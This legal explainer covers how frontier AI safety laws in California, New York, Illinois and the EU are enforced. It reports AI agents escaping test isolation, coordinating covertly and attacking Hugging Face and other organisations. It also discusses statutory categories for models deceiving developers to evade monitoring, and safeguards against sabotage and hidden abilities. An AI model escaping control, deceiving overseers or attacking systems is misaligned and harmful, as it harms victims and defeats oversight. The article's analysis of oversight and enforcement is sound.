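# Enforcing AI safety law against frontier developers: investigations, penalties and court proceedings

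## Which authorities enforce frontier AI law, and the stages of a case

Frontier AI law is the set of statutes that place safety duties on companies developing the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union's duties began to apply in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois begin in January 2027. To enforce these laws, a public authority investigates whether a company has met its duties and, if it has not, obtains a penalty or an order against it. In the three American states, a court usually has to impose the penalty. In the EU, the European Commission, the Union's executive, imposes it, and a court can review the decision.

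The state laws share most of their definitions. They cover frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The most extensive duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The laws address catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control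 of its developer or user.

### From duty to appeal

A case starts with a company's statutory duty to do or avoid something. All three state laws require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Suppose this happens at a large frontier developer and the company doesn't report it.

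Somebody then has to suspect a breach. If the company says nothing, the most likely source is an employee. When staff responsible for managing such risks have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, SB 53 protects them if they tell the Attorney General, the chief lawyer who represents the state in court.

An authority that suspects a violation investigates to gather evidence. In the United States, its main tool at this stage is the investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony issued before any lawsuit. The EU counterpart is the request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. If the investigating agency cannot sue, it hands the case to lawyers who can, a step called a referral.

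In an American state, the Attorney General then makes the formal accusation by filing a complaint, which opens the lawsuit and sets out the facts, the law and what the state wants from the court. The state is the plaintiff and the developer is the defendant, and each can demand documents and testimony from the other, a process called discovery. The case is civil, not criminal, so nobody faces prison, and the state ordinarily has to show only that its account is more likely true than not, a standard called "preponderance of the evidence". SB 53 uses both this standard and a stricter one in its rules on retaliation. An employee must show by a preponderance that whistleblowing contributed to the punishment, and the developer must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way regardless.

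If the two sides don't settle, the court decides the case and grants a remedy if the state wins. A civil penalty is money paid to the state for the breach, without a criminal conviction. Damages compensate a person who suffered harm. An injunction is an order to do something or to stop doing it. The losing side can appeal, asking a higher court to correct the decision. A limitation period sets how long after the conduct an authority may act.

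### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework" in the statute. The framework describes, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations, uses outside evaluators and secures model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). With each new or substantially modified model, the company must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Smaller frontier developers must publish a shorter transparency report and report incidents, but the penalty section applies only to large developers.

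Developers must report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Office reviews the reports, but it cannot sue, and SB 53 gives it no power to demand documents from a developer. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. SB 53 also overrides any rules on catastrophic risk that cities and counties adopt from 2025 on. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, but SB 53 creates no other private claim.

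SB 53 sets a single penalty ceiling of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity, according to the codified text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Some summaries wrongly describe a second tier reaching $10 million. The error may come from the first version of New York's RAISE Act, which allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

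Governor Kathy Hochul signed that first version on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of California's duties but changes how they are administered. Developers report to a dedicated office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. They must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file, naming its owners and contact persons, and pays its share of the office's costs.

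The office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT). It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A new research center at the state university in Binghamton will help it review safety frameworks. DIGIT can also make rules, including new reporting requirements. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power and may only accept an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of the state's.

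DIGIT can impose small penalties itself. After notice and a hearing, it can charge $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 over a full year, for a missing disclosure statement or for false information left uncorrected in one. It can also recover unpaid assessments. Only the Attorney General can act on violations that bear directly on safety, and has to sue to do so. These violations are unreported incidents, missing or deficient documents, misleading statements about risk, and departures from the company's own framework.

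Illinois was the third to enact such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it goes further than the other two laws by requiring a yearly independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the law is officially named, will take effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a safety framework and to commission an audit begin only on 1 January 2028. In its first year, the Act will therefore mainly cover disclosure statements, transparency reports, incident reports and misleading statements.

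In Illinois, a company must report an incident to two offices, the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. Both also receive a redacted copy of the audit report, in which an outside auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied. The emergency agency can impose the same penalty as DIGIT for filing failures, $1,000 a day. As in New York, only the Attorney General can seek the larger penalties, and the maximum amounts are the same. Neither state lets private parties sue over a violation of its Act.

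### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates far more than frontier models. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, describes a hybrid model in which national authorities and the Commission share enforcement. But the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, and it acts through its AI Office.

The Act uses the term "provider" where the American laws use "developer". The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source releases. Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this category once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of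 the American threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that point or learning that it will, according to the Future of Life Institute's overview of the Act. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents "without undue delay", but sets no fixed deadline for the reports.

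A European case can begin with a complaint from a company that builds on the model, a request from a national authority or an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Insiders can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The AI Office has so far tended to start with talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the office's first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

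Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require mitigation, and have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lays down the route to a fine:

1. The Commission may investigate before it opens proceedings. If the matter is urgent and a breach appears likely on first examination, it can also order interim measures at this stage, including keeping a model off the market.
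2. It opens proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings, the nearest European equivalent of a complaint.
3. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can ask to see the Commission's file. Outside lawyers and technical experts may read unredacted documents under conditions of secrecy.
4. The Commission either closes the proceedings or adopts a decision with a fine.

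The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if it continued, from when it ended. Each investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to ten years in total, not counting time the case spends in court. *Article 101* of the EU AI Act caps the fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the cap for any company with turnover above €500 million. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

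| Law | Main duties of the largest developers | Deadline for reporting an incident | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risk, incident reports | 15 days from discovery | Attorney General, in court | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Attorney General, in court; DIGIT for filing failures | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for filing failures | 1 January 2027 |
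| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California, plus a yearly disclosure statement and independent audit | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Attorney General, in court; emergency agency for filing failures | Same as New York | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| EU, AI Act (general-purpose models) | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary; for systemic risk also evaluation, mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | "Without undue delay" | Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026; models marketed before August 2025, 2 August 2027 |

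### Who holds the information and who can sue

These laws differ in how they assign the jobs of receiving reports, investigating and litigating. When the jobs are divided, officials who can act on a problem may never hear about it from those who receive the reports. California's SB 53 divides them the most. Critical safety incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which may share them with appropriate state agencies but does not have to, so whether the Attorney General ever builds a case on a report may depend on the Office passing it along. The quarterly summaries of internal-use risk are harder to share, because the sharing clause does not mention them and the Office must restrict them to personnel "with a specific need to know". These summaries may well contain the earliest written sign that a company has departed from its own framework.

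There are still two arguments for the division. The stronger is fairness, because when one body brings an accusation and another decides it, the accused gets a judge with no stake in the investigation. The other is that a company may write a franker report to an agency that handles emergencies than to the lawyers who might sue it, and in an emergency a frank report matters more than a penalty. SB 53 only partly supports this second argument, since the agency can forward the reports it receives and a careful company will write every report with a future lawsuit in mind.

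The EU gives up the separation between investigator and decision-maker to gain speed and continuity, so the office that reads a provider's documents can also test the model and prepare the fine. The right to reply, access to the file and full review by the Court of Justice are meant to compensate. Illinois leaves the decision to a court but sends incident reports directly to the Attorney General, who therefore relies less on chance to learn of incidents than under the other two state designs.

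New York's rule on sharing reports with the Attorney General falls between California's and Illinois's. DIGIT will receive registrations, incident reports and risk summaries from every large frontier developer active in the state, and the Act says that it "shall consider" passing the reports and summaries to the Attorney General "as appropriate". This includes the internal-use summaries that California's sharing clause leaves out. But the Act sets no deadline for a referral and no test for when one is due. Outsiders could not easily tell if DIGIT failed to make a referral, because incident reports are exempt from public-records requests in all three states.

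## What counts as a violation

Under SB 53, the California Attorney General can seek penalties against a large frontier developer that fails to publish or submit a compliant document, makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its safety framework, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. New York's RAISE Act penalises the same four breaches. In every case the state must prove that the company is a large frontier developer. It does not have to prove that the company meant to break the law, and only the failure to report an incident can depend on someone having been harmed.

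### The four breaches

A missing or non-compliant document is usually the simplest breach to prove. The state must show that a document was due and that the company never produced it, produced it late or left out required content. A transparency report, for example, is due by the day a model is deployed. A company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for a purpose other than mainly developing or evaluating it, so a model that stays inside the company needs no transparency report. The company may redact passages to protect interests such as trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

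A false or misleading statement takes more proof. It must concern catastrophic risk, the way the company manages that risk, or its compliance with its framework. The error must also be material, which in law roughly means important enough to affect a reasonable person's judgement. SB 53 does not limit the rule to published statements. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity alone is not enough. The text does not specify which side must prove good faith. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators added the exemption in amendments that also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

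For an unreported incident, the state must prove that the event fits one of four descriptions in the statute:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, under the conditions already described: outside a test designed to elicit this, and with materially increased catastrophic risk.

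The state must also prove that the company discovered the incident and missed the deadline. California's deadline runs from discovery, so it may never start for a company that never examines its own logs. New York's can also run from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, which state lawyers can prove from the facts staff had.

To prove that a company failed to follow its framework, the state must show what the framework required at the time and what the company did instead. The good-faith exemption does not apply, because the California Legislature limited it to statements. A company that honestly misread its own framework could therefore defeat a charge of misleading the public and still be liable for failing to follow the framework. The state must also establish which version was in force, because a company may change its framework at any time, provided that it publishes any material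 change and a justification within 30 days.

### Accidents, dangerous models and broken promises

A company can have a serious incident while complying with SB 53. Suppose a model deceives its developer and disables part of the monitoring. If the company had followed its framework throughout and reports the event on the tenth day, it has met its duties under the law. A company can also violate the law without any incident, for example by releasing a harmless model and publishing the transparency report a month late.

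SB 53 does not limit how dangerous a model may be, and a developer needs no state approval to release one. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and mitigations when deciding on a release, but the developer chooses how much risk to accept. If it accepts a high level of risk, describes this truthfully and follows its own procedure, the Attorney General has no case under SB 53, though other laws may allow one.

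A broken promise is a violation only if the promise is in the framework. A chief executive who tells an interviewer that the company will delay a model, and then releases it on time, has not departed from the framework. The remark could still count as a misleading statement, for example if the executive was describing how the company manages catastrophic risk and already knew there would be no delay. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk, so a company could argue that commitments in the same document on other subjects, such as lesser harms, fall outside the law.

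### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that within days a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that the release had violated SB 53. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, rates models by area of risk. Under it, the company will not release a model rated "high" in any area without first implementing safeguards (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity.

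OpenAI had applied several safeguards, including safety training, automated monitoring and a programme of trusted access to advanced capabilities. The complaint concerned a different set, meant for a model that itself acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) describes these as safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment" against misalignment, in which a model works against what its developers intended.

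The Midas Project read the framework as making these safeguards compulsory once the model was rated "high", and OpenAI did not appear to have them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework requires them only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods. It had included this clarification in the model's safety report. Its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy, so in its view the safeguards were not required.

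OpenAI weakened this reply by conceding that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous at all. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

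A court would start with the framework as it stood on the day of the release. If OpenAI's reading of that text is correct, the safety report only explained it, and the case would depend on whether the model had long-range autonomy. If the Midas Project's reading is correct, a sentence in a safety report was probably not enough to change the framework, because SB 53 requires a company to publish the modified framework itself. The words "large-scale internal deployment" also make a violation harder to prove, because they suggest that the duty depends on how OpenAI's own staff used the model, which an outsider cannot see from a public release.

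The same facts could support a charge of misleading the public. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes OpenAI as treating the model as high in cybersecurity and "activating the associated safeguards", although the company lacked definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. If those safeguards included the disputed ones, the statement was wrong. OpenAI could then invoke the good-faith exemption by showing that its reading of an unclear text was honest and reasonable. To defeat the charge of breaking the framework, it would instead need the court to accept its reading as correct, or to hold that the wording gave no fair notice, which is a constitutional defence.

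Courts usually interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and SB 53 calls for its terms to be construed liberally. Neither point favours OpenAI, which wrote the ambiguous sentence and could easily have amended it. But a framework is not a contract, and OpenAI still holds the decisive facts about autonomy and internal use. The public evidence makes a better case for opening an investigation than for imposing a penalty.

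### An agent that escapes a test

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. If an agent does something similar and injures nobody, that may well not be a critical safety incident under SB 53, though most people would call it a safety incident.

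Two of the four descriptions clearly do not apply. The agent broke into another company's systems but did not expose its own weights. The developer lost control of it, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A court could not easily read this wording to cover damage to data. In SB 53's separate chapter on whistleblowers, theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident if it damages property, so the drafters knew how to include property damage and left it out of the reporting duty. The California State Assembly analysis also records that amendments narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm".

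It is less clear whether the incident counts as harm from a materialised catastrophic risk. The agent carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded its developer's control, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes both kinds of conduct. Damage to intangible property also counts. But the definition requires a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and the natural reading is that such a risk materialises only when harm on that scale occurs. The state could argue instead that the risk was that large even though the agent caused less harm, but this reading would make many smaller intrusions reportable.

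That leaves deception of the developer. An agent that escapes its test environment through a flaw has subverted a control, but it has not obviously deceived anyone unless it also disguised its network traffic or falsified its logs. The exclusion for evaluations would not cover such deception during a test of hacking skill, because it applies only to evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour in question. The state would still have to show materially increased catastrophic risk, and an unplanned break-in at a real company is decent evidence of that. So the escape is probably reportable in California only if the agent used deception while escaping.

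New York would reach the same result from January 2027, because the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) uses the same four descriptions. The first version of the RAISE Act was broader. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request, could be a reportable event if this suggested that the model could cause critical harm. The amendment removed that category, but DIGIT could restore some of the coverage by adding reporting requirements.

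Even if the company had no duty to report the escape, it may have broken the law in another way. Its framework has to cover internal use, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight. If the company promised in its framework to isolate agents during tests and staff left a connection open, it failed to comply with the framework. If it publicly said that its test environments were secure, that statement could also have been misleading.

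### Whether the AI Act covers internal testing

The American laws clearly cover a developer's internal work on a model. SB 53 covers risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from deploying it, and the RAISE Act exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities but not a company's own testing. In the EU, the European Commission includes loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). An escaped agent fits that list well, but lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies before a model goes on the market.

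The dispute concerns an exemption for research, testing and development done before a company places a system on the market or puts it into service. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that placing a system on the market involves making it available in the Union, and that putting it into service means using it for its intended purpose for the first time. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

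*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Its questions to providers cover, among other things, whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

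Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He told Euronews that the Act's drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and that it would be a stretch to describe an escaped agent as put into service. An unnamed Commission official disagreed, telling Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing itself, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays both interviews, adds that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU and that the Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping a laboratory.

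Scannell's argument is easier to make from the text. Affecting a market is different from placing a product on it, and a company whose agent breaks into Hugging Face has not made the agent available to anyone. The rule on real-world testing helps the Commission only a little, because "testing" naturally reads as something a company sets out to do, and nobody planned the escape.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg described another theory, under which the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would not have to treat the escape as a market event, but it would still have to explain why the research exemption does not protect the assessment. One answer is that some of the Act's duties begin before release. For instance, a provider may have to notify the Commission about a model's computing power while the model is still being trained. Stan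 (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, also reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The theory would be strongest if the provider later put the escaped model on sale, because it would then have to assess that model's risks, and a known escape would be an obvious thing to include.

### Whether self-written rules reward vague promises

SB 53 leaves much of a framework's content to the company and then penalises departures from it. Critics can object that this gives companies a reason to promise less. The argument has four premises:

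1. Each company decides how specific its framework will be.
2. A court can find a breach of a specific commitment, such as running a named test before release, much more easily than a breach of a commitment to test "as appropriate".
3. A specific commitment therefore raises the penalties that the company can expect, and brings it nothing in return.
4. Companies write their frameworks with those penalties in mind.

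If all four premises hold, the penalty will make frameworks vaguer over time, and the public may learn less from them than it did when they were voluntary. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute lends some support to the second premise. The Midas Project could bring its complaint because OpenAI's framework tied a specific safeguard to a specific rating, and OpenAI defended itself by pointing to ambiguity in the framework's wording.

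The third premise is too strong. Companies published frameworks before any law required them to, so they must have expected some benefit, perhaps more trust from customers or staff. Publication also lets outsiders compare companies' commitments, and a company that materially weakens its framework has to publish a justification. This scrutiny works better against a visible retreat than against a framework that was vague from the start.

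A specific commitment is also less risky for a company than the argument implies, because the company can change it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53's demands as little more than adopting a plan of one's choice, communicating honestly about it and "changing it as needed". A company that finds a test useless can remove it from the framework and give its reasons. It risks a penalty only if it breaks the commitment without amending it. But the same freedom lets a company drop a useful commitment shortly before a release that the commitment would complicate.

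The duty not to mislead also leaves less room for vagueness. A company with an empty framework cannot safely tell the public that it has rigorous controls, because the framework would be evidence that the claim was misleading. But if the company keeps its public statements as vague as its framework, the state has little to prove false.

California's SB 53 lists ten topics that a developer's framework must cover, and omitting one is a violation. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and a few general sentences might satisfy that. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" the topics, which gives the state a better basis for challenging a framework that lacks detail. An earlier bill in the New York State Senate went further and required protocols specific enough for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the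 developer had followed them. Under that standard, a promise too vague to check would itself have been a violation. The final Act does not contain the standard, although DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to define what "in detail" requires.

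## How a regulator finds and investigates a suspected violation

Most of the conduct that frontier AI laws regulate takes place inside companies, where public authorities have no staff. Officials learn of a possible breach from a report, a complaint or a mismatch between what a company published and what it did. They then need legal powers to obtain evidence, which range from sending written questions to testing the model directly.

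### Where suspicion comes from

The statutes rely most on incident reports, which arrive within days from the people who know the facts. But the company decides whether an event meets the statutory definition, and the American definitions are narrow. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the company may not have had to report the break-in to California. The European definition of a serious incident also covers serious harm to property, and OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

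A company also cannot report an incident it has not noticed. California partly fills this gap by letting members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. In New York, outsiders will struggle to spot a missing report because, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out, neither the RAISE Act nor the state's announcement names any company the law covers. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), all three state laws let developers satisfy certain duties by meeting an equivalent federal standard. If such a standard had developers send incident reports to a federal agency instead, a state enforcer might have to ask that agency for them.

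Whistleblowers can reveal what a company would rather not report. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation, or when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. An engineer on a product team who sees something dangerous but lawful therefore has weaker protection than a colleague on the safety team. New York's general statute, Labor Law section 740, covers both kinds of report and extends to former employees and contractors.

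SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors at least quarterly. This leaves a dated record of who knew about a problem, which an investigator can later demand. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it works through the national laws of member states, so an employee in San Francisco can't rely on it against an American employer. Insiders also usually know only some of the relevant facts. Someone may know that colleagues skipped a test without knowing that the company had already removed it from the framework.

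An auditor sees more of the company's records and need not wait for something to go wrong. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. A proposed second version of New York's law would require audits by independent, state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). But a yearly audit can easily miss a problem that arises and disappears between audits, and an auditor who depends on the company for fees and documents may not investigate thoroughly. The AI Act has no comparable audit. The signatories of an open letter summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) object that the most demanding European duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

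Outsiders file complaints too. Hugging Face, the victim of a break-in, could describe what the agents did to its systems but not what OpenAI's staff had done to contain them. Rivals can judge whether a claimed test result is plausible, and they have a commercial reason to complain. The AI Office promises confidentiality for complaints from companies that build on another provider's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). MLex reported in August 2025, a year before the enforcement powers took effect, that the Commission was relying on alerts from the Act's scientific panel to investigate potential violations.

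The Midas Project built its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex by comparing OpenAI's framework with the model's safety report and release. An agency could do the same for every large developer at little cost. It would need to save every version of each framework, along with release dates, transparency reports and executives' public statements. It could then spot late reports, missing topics and commitments that a company dropped shortly before a release. It would learn much less about models that a company does not release.

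### Sharing confidential reports between states

New York will hold incident reports and risk summaries that other states would like to see. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sending them through a platform that financial regulators already use, which could give the states a secure channel.

Narayan begins with the danger of unreleased models, which companies often run internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products have. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in were copies of an internal research model. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and had turned off the safeguards that normally block such activity. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found an unintended way to communicate, reached the internet together and coordinated the attack.

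Sharing the reports with other states is practical because state financial regulators already exchange confidential records on companies that operate in many states, and DIGIT is part of one of these regulators. Another state could not enforce the RAISE Act, but its attorney general could use a shared report to decide whether to investigate under that state's consumer protection law. The main drawback is the risk of leaks. The reports may describe weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and another state's public-records law may not protect them as New York's does, so New York would need binding confidentiality terms before sharing them.

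Sharing also doesn't expand what companies must report. If an escape from a test falls outside the definition of a critical safety incident, no state receives a report of it. The summaries of internal-use risk would probably be more useful to other states than the incident reports, because companies must file the summaries even when nothing has gone wrong.

### Voluntary questions

An authority can ask a company for answers. The attorneys general of 15 states, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote jointly to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach, relying on consumer protection, data privacy and other laws. California, New York and Illinois did not sign. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition demanded that the company preserve all potentially relevant documents, data and communications,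 and protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct. It also called on OpenAI to stop the testing that led to the breach until the company could show that such testing was safe.

The letter does not bind OpenAI, but its demand to preserve evidence has some force because a court can punish a company for destroying records once it had reason to expect a lawsuit. OpenAI could hardly deny having had reason to expect one after 15 attorneys general wrote to it. A state would need an injunction to force the company to stop the testing. The coalition also seems to have misunderstood part of what happened. The Pennsylvania announcement says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, while Narayan describes most of the agents as copies of a model that was never available to the public. An enforcer that relies on public information can easily make such mistakes, and a defendant will point them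 out.

A large frontier developer that misled the California Attorney General about catastrophic risk, even in a voluntary reply, could commit a new violation of SB 53.

The AI Office relied on voluntary cooperation until August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the office's approach in that period as very cooperative. The AI Act still allows the office to hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before demanding information or access to a model.

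### Requests for information in the EU

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the documents that a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the provider has to supply, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had said compliance would become mandatory in August 2026.

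The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests went to only some developers of the most advanced models, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with several. She did not name the recipients. The Commission asked how the developers protect their models, physically and digitally, against theft by humans or AI. It also asked how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

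Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". EU competition law uses the same term for a request that a company may decline to answer, although it may not answer misleadingly. Under that law, only a request by formal decision is compulsory. The AI Act does not draw this distinction and obliges the provider to supply the information. According to Euractiv, however, the Commission follows a similar sequence in practice. It sends a second request if the first goes unanswered and only then threatens a fine, so a company that ignored the first letter would probably gain some time.

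The requests about the agent incidents followed in October, according to Stanciuc. Uuk, citing a Commission spokesperson, writes that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control and model monitoring on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

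As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced the formal proceedings that Stanciuc reports it is planning. Opening them could lead to fines for OpenAI and Anthropic but would give investigators no new powers, because the Commission can already demand information and test models.

### Subpoenas for documents

American investigators use a subpoena when a company won't hand over documents voluntarily, or when they don't trust it to hand over all of them. In California, section 11180 and the following sections of the Government Code allow the head of a state department, including the Attorney General as head of the Department of Justice, to investigate violations of the law and matters within the department's jurisdiction. Their powers under section 11181 include subpoenaing documents and witnesses, sending written questions (interrogatories), and inspecting and copying records. The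 Attorney General can issue a subpoena without a judge's approval.

California has already used this power against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and served an investigative subpoena on the company in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state has also accused OpenAI of obstructing its subpoenas.

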